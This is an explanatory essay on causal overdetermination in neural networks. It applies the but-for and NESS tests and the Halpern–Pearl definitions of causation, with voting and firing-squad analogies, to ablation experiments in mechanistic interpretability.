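# What causes a neural network's output when many weak components contribute and none is needed

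## Votes, firing squads and network outputs: the problem and its basic terms

Causal overdetermination occurs when an outcome has more causes than it needs. The stock examples are a landslide vote, in which a candidate wins over a committee eleven to nothing, and a firing squad, in which ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and each bullet would have killed him by itself. Both outcomes have causes, since the prisoner would have lived if nobody had fired. But removing any single vote or shot would not have changed the outcome.

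In artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, dozens or hundreds of small parts sometimes push towards the same answer, and the network would still give that answer if any one of them were removed. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings explain its behaviour, because its main experiment is to switch a part off and see what changes.

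The experiment applies an old test of causation, the but-for test. An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation around this idea in 1973 and later revised it heavily because of trouble with backup causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use votes to show where the test fails. When Mr B beats Mr G by 6–5, each of his six voters is a but-for cause of the win, because Mr B would have lost if that voter had gone the other way. At 11–0 none of his voters is a but-for cause. The same is true even at 7–4, because Mr B would still win 6–5 if any one of his voters switched. Adding support for an outcome therefore seems to leave it without any causes.

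### Scores, components and margins

A language model reads a text and gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the simplest setting, the output is the token with the highest score. A stack of layers computes these scores. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. A *component* is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, an expert (one of several parallel blocks, only some of which run on a given token) or a connection between such parts.

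A *feature* is a pattern of activity that tracks some property of the text, though Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that practitioners sometimes use the word for the property itself. Features differ from components because many components can carry the same feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit whose activity separates function words such as "the" from content words. Switching the unit off changed the network's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm; a lead of one nat makes an option about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.) The paper attributes this small effect to redundancy, because training had spread the feature over many components. An experimenter has to remove the pattern from all of them at once to see what it does.

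The comparison with voting is fairly close, because the components really do add up. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes its input from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of all earlier layers' outputs and the original embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the input token. They show that the heads within a layer add up in the same way. Write *e* for the embedding and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ for what the components add. Write *w* for the direction in which one option gains on another. The lead of the first option over the second is then

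margin = (*w*·*e* + *w*·*c*₁ + *w*·*c*₂ + … + *w*·*c*ₙ) / *ρ*

Each term is the push from one component, negative if it favours the rival, and *ρ* is the overall size of the stream, which the network divides by before computing the scores. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested this decomposition on a task where the prompt gives a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels (such as foo after pleasant ones and bar after complaints) and the model labels a new sentence. The measured contributions of all the heads and MLPs summed to the model's margin with an average error of about 0.05 nats.

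The sum has two complications. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the final rescaling is not linear, so no single contribution separates cleanly from the rest. This affects the size of the lead but not its sign, because *ρ* is positive and the sum alone determines which of two options is ahead. More seriously, later components take their input from earlier ones, so removing an early component may change what the later ones add.

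The *margin* of an output is its lead over the nearest rival, and the output flips only when it loses more support than that. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured this in three small language models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. The right answer is Scar, and the tempting wrong answer is Simba. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, overwrote the neurons' activity with the values they take when the question is only who the main character is. The margin of Scar over Simba shrank gradually as more neurons were overwritten. The smallest subset that reversed it had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. These are pilot-scale results, on at most 11 questions per model, but they show a gradual change in the margin producing an abrupt change of answer.

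### Ablation and its baseline

An *ablation* replaces a component's activity with a stand-in value, called the *baseline*, to see what changes. The choice of baseline determines what it means for a component to be absent. In the committee vote, if absent voters abstain, the candidate still wins 1–0 with ten missing, but if they count as votes for the other side, six absences reverse the result.

As a baseline, experimenters set a component's activity to zero, to its average over a collection of texts, or to its value on some other text. None of these is inherently neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a component's resting state. Averages can also mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle, but whose average is the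 circle's centre, a state the pair never takes.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's activity into its usual level and its deviation from that level on the present input. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only the deviation. Their effects can differ greatly. In another experiment, Yavuz had the model Qwen3-0.6B answer two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions barely changed it, because those values hardly vary (a typical activity was 2.53 and a typical deviation 0.12). So the answer depended on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that they held information specific to Paris. Whether they "contributed to the answer Paris" therefore depends on whether the baseline is zero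 or their values on other capital questions.

Researchers can also ablate the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that set a head to zero after the network had mixed the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so it deleted a slice of the mixture. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, the faulty method and the corrected one produced lists of the five most important heads that had no head in common.

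### A causal model, and the running example

Researchers use a *structural causal model* to specify exactly what an ablation changes and what it leaves alone. The model is a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value from the others. Some variables instead take their values from outside the model, and a setting of these is the *context*. An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, the equation X = Y + U makes X equal to 5 when Y is 3 and U is 2, and X would have been 6 if Y had been 4.

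A network fits this scheme unusually well. The prompt is the context, the components' activities are the variables, and an ablation is an intervention. The trained weights supply the equations, which researchers in most sciences have to guess. As Mueller stresses, the causal graph is also complete, and an experimenter can set any variable to any value and rerun the network.

Take a network with 200 components that each add one unit towards an answer A, which needs 121 units to win. On the prompt in question all 200 are active:

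C₁ = 1, C₂ = 1, …, C₂₀₀ = 1

S = C₁ + C₂ + … + C₂₀₀

output = A if S is at least 121, otherwise B

Suppose every component has a baseline of 0 and the rival B has a fixed score of 120.5, with the half unit included only to rule out ties. A's margin is then 200 − 120.5 = 79.5. A still wins with 121 if any 79 components are removed, but B wins if any 80 are. If the baseline is −1 instead, so that an absent component counts against A, removing 40 is enough for B to win.

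In real networks, contributions differ in size, and some work against the output. Gao and Gao found 24 heads that push against the most recently seen label, and removing them together nearly tripled the margin. The example leaves out these complications to isolate the causal question.

### Addition, saturation and backups

People tend to call a part redundant whenever the network can do without it. The word then covers arrangements that work quite differently.

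The contributions of the 200 components *add*, so removing any one lowers S from 200 to 199, and measuring S will reveal the loss. Other scores *saturate*. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone drives the third close to its maximum, and with both active it rises barely any further. Removing one therefore hardly changes the score, but removing both makes it collapse. This is overdetermination in the full sense, as in the firing squad, and measuring the score more precisely does little to help detect it.

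In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Alice, whom a lender turns down because she is a woman. Her bad credit would also have led to a refusal, but the lender refuses her before anyone checks it. Under the but-for test, her gender played no part in the refusal, which is clearly wrong. In the most popular example in the literature, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together, the case is one of overdetermination. If Suzy's hits first, the bottle is already broken when Billy's arrives, and only her throw broke it. Chockler and Halpern show that a model with variables only for the throws and the shattering cannot distinguish these cases. It needs further variables for whose rock hits, with an equation by which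 Billy's hits only if Suzy's does not. Similarly, in a network, some attention heads act as backups for others, so an experimenter who removes the main component has to measure what the backup does as well as the output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, devised a test that tells addition from saturation. They looked at places in GPT-2 small where several connections feed one component, removed either one connection or two, and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. For connections that they had classed as additive, removing two did significantly more damage than removing one. For those they had classed as interchangeable, removing a single one had little effect. (They also found connections that work only jointly, where losing one is as bad as losing two.)

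A year earlier, Mueller had written that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when causes converge on one effect, their contributions usually add. The newer result supplies examples of saturation in a small model. It doesn't establish how common saturation is, because the number of connections of each type varied greatly with the search method. The additive connections did contribute more to the output. Yavuz's neurons suggest a mixture of addition and saturation. On questions of the Lion King type, the combined effect of a subset of neurons averaged about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects.

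### How a sum becomes an overdetermined choice

Even if every contribution in a network were perfectly additive, its answers could still be overdetermined, because an answer carries less information than a score. Each of the 200 components is a but-for cause of S being 200, since without it S would have been 199. But none is a but-for cause of the output being A, because in the model's last equation the output depends only on whether S reached 121, and S exceeded that by 79.

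The same loss happens whenever experimenters count right answers. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's word-copying problems right, and when accuracy is that high, it can miss changes in confidence that leave the chosen word in place. The probability of the correct word does show these changes, because it varies continuously. Removing one of five selected heads lowered the logarithm of that probability by an average of 0.41 nats on fresh examples, compared with 0.03 for a head drawn at random. Gao and Gao found support spread even more evenly across heads. The most important head in Qwen3-4B had an effect of 0.14 nats on a task where the margin was about 1.3, so on a typical prompt no one head could change the label. Yet removing 20 heads together had an effect of 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random ones made almost no difference.

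Measuring only the score, and ignoring the answer, is a good way to find the parts involved. But people usually want to know why the model gave the answer it did, such as why it answered "Scar" or refused a request. A list of 200 small effects on the score does not obviously explain that event.

Ablating any one of the 200 components leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating all of them together removes it. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have identified the cause as every component, only certain groups of components, each component to some degree, a small circuit, or the total S. Some doubt that the cause has any short description.

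## The view that every contributing component is a cause

Brennan and Sayre-McCord point out in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) that when an election is decided by one vote, the winner's voters are jointly sufficient for the victory and individually necessary for it. The same is true of any six voters in Mr B's 11–0 win over Mr G, considered without the other five, because six votes are enough to win and five are not. Every voter belongs to at least one such group of six. On the most inclusive view of overdetermination, belonging to such a group is enough to be a cause, so all eleven voters caused the win, and every component that pushed a network towards its answer caused the answer.

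Much of the view's appeal comes from symmetry. Mr B's win surely had causes, and the eleven votes are exactly alike, so nothing could make one a cause and not another. Extra support from other people also doesn't seem to undo what a voter contributed.

### The NESS test

The idea comes from the law, where the but-for test would let every wrongdoer off if there were enough of them that none was needed for the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described an alternative in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from 1985 on as the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually held. *Wright causation in tort law*, on adambrown.info, recounts a pollution case of Wright's in which there are seven units of pollution and five are enough to do the damage. Each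 unit is a cause because it is necessary to a set made up of itself and four others, even though two more units are present.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who held that the antecedent of a causal law is a whole set of conditions with no superfluous members. They call but-for causation "strong necessity" and the NESS relation "weak necessity". They treat the but-for test as a corollary of NESS that works only without overdetermination.

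The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a similar idea, the INUS condition, in 1965. An INUS condition is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A vote in the 11–0 election is an INUS condition. It cannot win alone, but it is a necessary part of a group of six votes that is enough to win, and a different six would also have been enough. Taken literally, the INUS definition excludes a bullet from the firing squad, because one bullet is enough by itself. The bullet does qualify under NESS, since a sufficient set can have one member.

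### What "sufficient" means

Wright's wording leaves "sufficient" undefined, and Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, uses one of Wright's cases to show why that matters. Paula poisons a cup of tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect, so the shot is the cause of death. Yet the poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for her death, and the poisoning is a necessary element of that set. Wright answered that the set lacks a condition, because the poison could cause Victoria's death only if she was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the set guarantees her death anyway, because if she is not alive by then, she is already dead. It is also hard to know where to stop if missing conditions must be added, since the set would also have to include that Victoria was not immune to the poison and that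 nobody had given her an antidote.

A causal model fixes the variables and equations in advance. A set of events is then *sufficient* for an outcome if setting the variables to those values produces the outcome in every context. Halpern calls the set *strongly sufficient* if it remains sufficient when one adds any other events that really happened. An event is a cause of the outcome if there is a set *T* such that:

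- *T* contains the event, and everything in *T* actually happened;
- *T* is strongly sufficient for the outcome;
- *T* without the event is not strongly sufficient.

Suppose the model includes a variable for whether Victoria is alive until the poison takes effect and then dies. This does not happen, because the shot kills her first. If we hold that fact fixed along with the poisoning, her death no longer follows in a context where nobody shoots. The poisoning is therefore not strongly sufficient, so it does not count as a cause.

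Requiring a set to guarantee the outcome in every context is too strict. If bad weather can cancel an election, no set of votes guarantees a winner in all weather, so the victory would have no cause. Halpern avoids this by checking only a chosen range of contexts. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) holds the actual context fixed and requires the set to guarantee the outcome whatever values the other variables take. In a network, that means keeping the prompt the same and varying the other components.

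Beckers also argues that Wright meant causation to run along chains. If one event is a direct NESS cause of a second, and the second is a direct NESS cause of a third, then the first is a cause of the third. Allowing chains counts too many events as causes. If Suzy does not throw her rock, Billy's rock hits the bottle, so her *not* throwing becomes a cause of the shattering. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition, which gives the *counterfactual NESS* definition. An event must cause the outcome along some path of intermediate variables, and some alternative to the event must not cause the same outcome along that path or any part of it. In one of his examples, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot is a cause because it kills directly, while his failure to shoot would have killed along a different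 path, through the supervisor. The definition also correctly counts an attention head as a cause when its backup becomes active only if the head is off.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

NESS selects some of the facts and ignores the rest. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl instead *change* some of the facts and apply the but-for test to the altered situation. They call the supposed change a *contingency*. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, models the 11–0 election with one variable for each voter and one for the winner. The original definition, from 2001, shows in four steps that voter 1's vote was a cause of Mr B's win:

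1. Both events happened. Voter 1 chose Mr B, and Mr B won.
2. There is a contingency in which the win depends on voter 1. Let voters 2 to 6 switch to Mr G, so that the score is 6–5. If voter 1 switches as well, Mr B loses 5–6.
3. With voter 1 back on his side, Mr B wins under the contingency, and he still wins if any variables outside the contingency are held at their actual values. Voters 7 to 11 did choose Mr B, so holding them there makes no difference.
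4. The proposed cause has no superfluous parts. A single vote has nothing to trim.

The updated definition, from 2005, makes the third step stricter by requiring that Mr B also win if only some or none of the five voters switch. He does, with results ranging from 7–4 to 11–0, so all eleven votes are causes under both definitions.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a case where the tightening matters. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with his own gun. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause because the death would depend on it if B shot and C did not. The updated definition does not, because if C holds his fire and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives. Like A's loading, a component's writing of information that no later component uses on this prompt should not count as a cause of the answer.

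NESS often agrees with these definitions but is not equivalent to them. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, compares six meanings of "sufficient" and concludes that neither the original nor the updated definition captures NESS. One reason is that a contingency can include things that did not happen.

### The 200 components

In the running example, with a baseline of 0, any 121 of the 200 components form a minimal sufficient set for A. The number of such sets is

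200! / (121! × 79!) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁵⁷

and each component belongs to 60.5% of them. One would have been enough to make it a cause, so all 200 pass the NESS test. They also pass both Halpern–Pearl definitions. The contingency is that 79 of the others drop to 0, which leaves a total of 121 with the component and 120 without it.

The choice of baseline can overturn this result. With a baseline of −1, a sufficient set needs 161 members, but there are still about 5 × 10⁴¹ minimal sets, and all 200 components are still causes. Suppose instead that the baseline is a component's average over many prompts, and that this average is 0.6. With every component at baseline the total is 120, so any three components at full strength are enough for A, and all 200 are causes. If the average is 0.61, the total at baseline is 122. A then wins with every component at baseline, so the empty set is sufficient and *none*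 of the 200 is a cause, even though the network's behaviour on the prompt hasn't changed. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, whose activity hardly varied from one capital to another, show that this choice arises in practice.

Adding 30 active components that each take one unit away from A brings the total to 170. A set of 121 supporters is then no longer strongly sufficient, because the opponents' activity is one of the facts that can be added to it, so 151 are needed. All 200 supporters are still causes and the opponents are not, since no sufficient set needs an opponent. But if one opponent takes away two units on ordinary prompts and only one here, and its ordinary value is the baseline, a set of 151 supporters is one unit short unless it also includes that opponent's activity here. That opponent is then a cause of A.

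The definitions disagree when contributions differ greatly in size. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Under NESS, only Julie caused his death, because any sufficient set has to include her dose, which is enough alone. The original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions also count Jane as a cause, and Dyrkolbotn agrees with them. Few people would excuse Jane if she had given 99% of a lethal dose, and anyone who thinks 1% is too little to count has to say where the line falls. He proposes that a cause is anything that makes a causal contribution.

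Jane's status under the Halpern–Pearl definitions still depends on what Julie could have done. Halpern makes the same point with two polluters, one releasing 15 units of effluent and the other 13, where 14 units are enough to cause harm. The smaller polluter is not a cause if the larger can release only 15 units or nothing, but it is a cause if the larger could also have released 4. Similarly, suppose one component adds 150 units towards A and thirty others add one each. The thirty are not causes if an experimenter can only switch the large component on or off, but they become causes if the experimenter can turn it down to 100. The claim that every contributor is a cause is therefore safest when all contributions are small.

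The chain rule creates a further problem when the model includes the running total S. With the 30 opponents present, S is exactly 170 because of the values of all 230 components, so each component is a direct NESS cause of S = 170. That total is a direct cause of A, so the chain rule makes the opponents causes of A. Counterfactual NESS excludes the opponents, but it also excludes the 200 supporters, because if a supporter had been off, S would have been 169, and its being off would have caused A along the same path. If the model omits S, the supporters are causes again. The Halpern–Pearl definitions and Halpern's version of NESS, which do not use chains, count the 200 supporters and exclude the opponents whether or not the model includes S. That is a good reason to prefer them for networks, where researchers can measure the total and will often want it in the model.

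### Livengood's elections

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood argues against theories of this kind in *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (2013). In an email that The American Prospect (2011) published, he wrote that the paper criticizes them "for saying weird things about three-candidate elections".

In one of his cases, a Republican beats a Democrat by a landslide in a district where Jack, a Republican, and Jill, a Democrat, both abstain. Under the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough Republican voters had switched sides, one more Democratic vote would have changed the result. The NESS test also counts abstentions as causes. In a district of ten where eight vote Republican, five Republican votes and Jill's abstention guarantee a win, at worst by 5–4, whereas the five votes alone might only tie. By the same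 reasoning, a network component that is inactive on this prompt but could have pushed against A is a cause of A, so the list of causes can be much longer than the list of active components.

The better-known case has 19 voters. If A beats B by 17–2, A's 17 voters are causes of the victory and B's two are not. But if a third candidate, C, is also on the ballot and gets no votes, B's two voters become causes of A's victory too. This is because, if eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would lead 9–2–8, and that win would depend on both of B's voters staying with B. If one of them also chose C, A and C would tie at nine.

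NESS avoids this result. The votes outside a set might all go to B, so a set guarantees A's victory only if it contains at least ten votes for A, and adding a vote for B never helps. The Halpern–Pearl definitions have the same problem when applied to language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. A component that promotes "Simba" could count as a cause of "Scar" because it might have promoted some third name. This can happen when the component's replacement value comes from another prompt, but not in a simple sum with a baseline of zero, where an absent component promotes no token.

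Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, answers that the models are too crude. Some voters are such firm supporters that their votes belong to the fixed background, which cannot contain causes. If enough of A's 17 voters are like that, the model rules out the contingency in which eight of them switch to C. A less drastic fix is to allow only contingencies at least as normal as what happened. It would have been normal for Jill to vote Democrat but bizarre for Jack to do so, so only Jill's abstention is a cause. Halpern uses the same reasoning to explain why people say that Ralph Nader caused Al Gore to lose the 2000 American presidential election, but not that Gore caused Nader to lose it.

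These remedies are sensible, but they fit poorly with the view that every contributor is a cause. Treating loyal voters as background excludes B's two voters as causes, but it also excludes many of A's. Halpern accepts this, and notes that analysts of a close vote in Congress credit the swing voters, not the staunch ones. By that standard, a component that is reliably active on prompts of this kind would not be a cause of the answer, however much it added. Halpern's later, modified definition allows other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. It also excludes B's voters, but under it none of the 17 votes is a cause by itself.

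### Listing causes and choosing an explanation

Even a correct list of causes may not explain much. Saying that all 200 components caused the answer adds little to saying that they were active and pushed towards it.

Defenders reply that the test is meant to identify causes, not to select the most important ones. Wright and Puppe separate causation "in its basic sense" from picking out the conditions that matter most for some purpose. Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, start from the observation that people who explain an event highlight some of its causes and ignore others, and they study how people do this with the 2020 American presidential election. In Halpern's example, a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash just after a break-up. A road engineer will point to the sharp bend, a politician to the drinking age and a psychologist to the break-up, and they can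 all be right. Berker, in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, questions whether votes are causes at all. He holds that each vote helps determine the winner whatever the margin, but by *grounding* rather than causation, because the votes make it the case that somebody has won and do not bring it about as a further event.

The division of labour suits courts better than interpretability. A court decides whether a particular defendant's act was a cause, whereas a researcher studying a network usually starts with no particular component in mind, and most of the work is choosing among the contributors. The test is still useful as a filter. Given a sensible model and baseline, it excludes components that pushed against the output and backups that were never used, but it doesn't exclude the 200 merely because there were too many of them.

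Even then, this view cannot show how much redundancy there was. All 200 components would be causes whether A needed 1 unit, 121 or 200. However, to change the answer, an experimenter would have to remove all 200 components if A needed 1 unit, 80 if it needed 121, and only one if it needed 200.

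## The view that only sets of components are causes

On a stricter view, no single voter caused Mr B's 11–0 win, because he would still have won without that voter. But any six of his voters together caused it, because he would have lost 5–6 if those six had voted for Mr G. Similarly, when a network's answer has more support than it needs, no single component causes it, but some sets of components do.

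This view applies the but-for test to groups of components. Its best-known version is Halpern's modified definition of causation, published in 2015.

### The modified definition

The older Halpern–Pearl definitions allow us to test voter 1 by imagining that five other voters switched sides. The modified definition forbids this. We may freeze other variables at the values they actually had, but we may not change them. A set of events is a cause of an outcome if:

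1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the events in the set had been different in some way, with some (or none) of the other variables frozen at their actual values.
3. No smaller set within this one meets the first two conditions.

Freezing handles cases where a cause has a backup. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause by itself. An experimenter can do the same in a network by holding a backup head at its original activity while ablating the main one.

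Freezing does not help with overdetermination. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. If we take away the lightning, the match still starts the fire, whether we freeze it or not. Preventing the fire requires removing both, so the cause is the pair. Halpern calls the lightning and the match each *part of a cause*. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a but-for cause and therefore a cause by itself. The older definitions do not distinguish these cases, since they count the lightning and the match as separate causes in both. Halpern grants that this may be a point in favour of the older definitions, because what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under his new definition.

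In Halpern's model of the 11–0 election, the modified definition gives 462 causes, one for each group of six voters. At 7–4 the causes are pairs of voters, and at 6–5 they are single voters. The size of a cause therefore reflects the winner's margin, which a list of individual causes does not show.

Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. The reverse is false. In Livengood's 17–2–0 election, B's two voters are causes under the older definitions but belong to no cause under the modified one. Any eight of A's voters form a cause under the modified definition, because A would have lost 9–10 if they had switched to B.

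Beckers constructs twelve alternatives to this definition and, judging mostly by Halpern and Pearl's own examples, prefers one of them. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

### Sets of 80

In the running example, with a baseline of 0, A survives the loss of any 79 components but not of any 80. Every set of 80 components is therefore a cause of A, and no set of any other size is. The number of causes is

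200! / (80! × 120!) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁵⁷

and each component is part of 40% of them.

These sets of 80 differ from the minimal sufficient sets of the NESS test, which have 121 members. Removing a set of 80 prevents A when all the other components stay as they were, whereas a sufficient set produces A when all the others are at baseline. Because 80 and 121 add up to 201, one more than the number of components, every set of 80 shares at least one member with every set of 121. Removing any 80 components therefore breaks every sufficient set.

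The size of a cause depends on the baseline. With a baseline of −1, any 40 components form a cause. With a baseline of 0.6, a cause needs 198 components, and with 0.61 there is again no cause.

The modified definition gives more stable verdicts when contributions differ in size. If one polluter releases enough to do the harm alone and another does not, only the larger polluter is a cause, regardless of what smaller amounts it could have released. Halpern notes, though, that the law would usually hold the smaller polluter partly to blame.

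A cause can also include something that did not happen. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause of the man's survival. Suppose our network has one more component, which is inactive on this prompt but would subtract 79 units from A if active. Its inactivity and the activity of any one of the 200 components then form a two-member cause. This pair cannot be a cause if ablation only switches components off, but it can be if the replacement values come from other prompts.

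### Variables for the mechanism

Adding variables to the model can turn a part of a cause into a cause by itself. Halpern adds three to the dry forest example, for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone and by both together. The forest burns if any of the three is true, and in fact only the last is. If we hold the match-alone variable at its actual value, false, and remove the lightning, the forest doesn't burn, because we have blocked the match from starting the fire by itself. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

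Halpern regards this as an advantage. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, but by a different mechanism, and a model that includes these variables suits someone who cares about the mechanism. But if we add only the match-alone variable, the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is not even part of a cause. Someone who wanted to blame a particular event could therefore choose the variables that give that result.

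We can do the same to the running example by adding a variable for "exactly 121 components are active", another for "exactly 122", and so on up to 200, and letting the output be A if any of them is true. If we freeze "exactly 199" as false and switch off one component, the count drops to 199, but all the variables are false, so the output is B. Each of the 200 components is now a cause by itself, even though the network computes the same answer from the same prompt.

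An experimenter can freeze a variable only if something in the network corresponds to it. A neuron that fired when exactly 199 components were active could be frozen, but a network that only adds has no such neuron. It does have the total S, but when S is included in the model, the causes are still the sets of 80. Halpern checks a small case of this kind, in which two people vote for a measure that needs one vote and a machine counts the votes. The two votes still form a single cause.

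### One cause with several members

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, also allow several elements to form one cause jointly, but they identify different sets. Their account comes from integrated information theory. They start by treating every state of the inputs as equally likely, then calculate how much the outcome raises the probability of the actual state of each set of inputs. The cause is the set with the largest increase, or a smaller set within it if the increase is the same.

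One of their examples is a majority gate with four inputs, which turns on if at least three of them are on. Suppose A, B and C are on and D is off. Of the 16 possible input states, five turn the gate on, and A, B and C are all on in two of those five. Learning that the gate is on raises the probability that all three are on from 1/8 to 2/5, a gain of log₂ 3.2, or about 1.68 bits. The gain is 1.26 bits for A and B alone and 0.68 bits for A alone, so the cause is A, B and C together.

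If D is also on, four trios tie, and Albantakis and colleagues say it is undetermined which trio is the cause. They prove that when a unit needs *k* active inputs to fire, its cause is always a set of exactly *k* inputs. So in the running example, the cause of A is one set of 121 components, but which set is undetermined.

This is nearly the reverse of what Halpern's modified definition implies about the forest fire. When either the lightning or the match is enough, Halpern counts the pair as the cause, while Albantakis and colleagues count only one of the two, and no fact determines which. When the fire needs both, Halpern counts each as a cause, while Albantakis and colleagues count only the pair. They insist on a single cause to avoid counting the lightning, the match and the pair as three separate causes of one fire. But it is hard to see what we learn from being told that one of 10⁵⁷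 identical sets was the cause if nothing makes it that set rather than another. They do give individual components a role, because they treat effects separately from causes, and each of the 200 components has A as its effect.

### Ablating several components at once

If causes are sets, experiments that ablate one component at a time will miss them, a criticism Mueller made of interpretability research in 2024. Backup components are easier to find, because an experimenter can ablate a component already known to matter and see which others take over. With simultaneous overdetermination, there is no obvious component to ablate first, and only testing every combination could guarantee that no cause is missed.

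Since that is impossible, Mueller suggests several partial remedies:

- Search over sets greedily, adding one component at a time.
- Inject activity into components that are off, as well as ablating those that are on, and keep a component if either intervention matters.
- Use more varied prompts. A neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms may both promote country names and look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but other questions will separate them.
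- Build toy models with known overdetermination and use them to develop search methods.

Greedy search works well on the running example. At each step, the experimenter tries removing each remaining component and keeps the removal that hurts A most. Finding a set of 80 this way takes 12,840 tests. Greedy search works much less well on two saturating neurons, because removing either one first has almost no effect, so the first tests don't show that either matters. Injection has the opposite strengths. It can identify a neuron that is enough by itself, but adding one unit to an otherwise silent network will not produce an answer that needs 121.

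Mueller acknowledged that there were no confirmed cases in large language models at the time, and that experimenters can find additive contributions one at a time. In practice, researchers can still miss these contributions because they usually discard effects below some threshold. Removing one of our 200 components lowers the margin by about 1.3%, so a 2% threshold would discard all of them. Mueller argues that missing even a few components could bias the findings, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

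One way to choose the set is to include every component that carries a given feature, then remove the feature from all of them at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* accordingly treats the firing of one unit as evidence that the feature is in use, not as the cause of a particular word.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests combinations of components of a model's weights. Ideally, ablating *any* combination of the components classed as unimportant should leave the output unchanged. Ablating them all together is a weaker test, because their effects can cancel. If one component adds ten units and another takes ten away, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. There are too many combinations to check, so the method samples them at random.

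### Computing every cause

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every cause of a prediction under the modified definition. Its variables are yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a loan applicant has high expenses, rather than components inside the network. A causal model specifies how these facts affect one another.

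The algorithm tries single variables first, then pairs, then larger sets, and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. For each remaining set, it searches over which other variables to freeze. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for a whole group of these choices at once. If the bounds show that the prediction always stays the same, it discards the group. If they show that the prediction always changes, it has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again.

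In one example, a network rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant has high expenses, unsecured debts and a guarantor, but neither a high income nor negative cash flow. One cause of the rating is the lack of a high income. The other is the combination of high expenses and unsecured debts, with cash flow held fixed.

Given three minutes per prediction, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables. A third of the runs failed at 30 variables, and all failed at 34. Each variable can be part of the cause, frozen, or left alone, so 28 variables give up to 3²⁸ combinations (about 2.3 × 10¹³). With 200 components, the maximum would be about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵.

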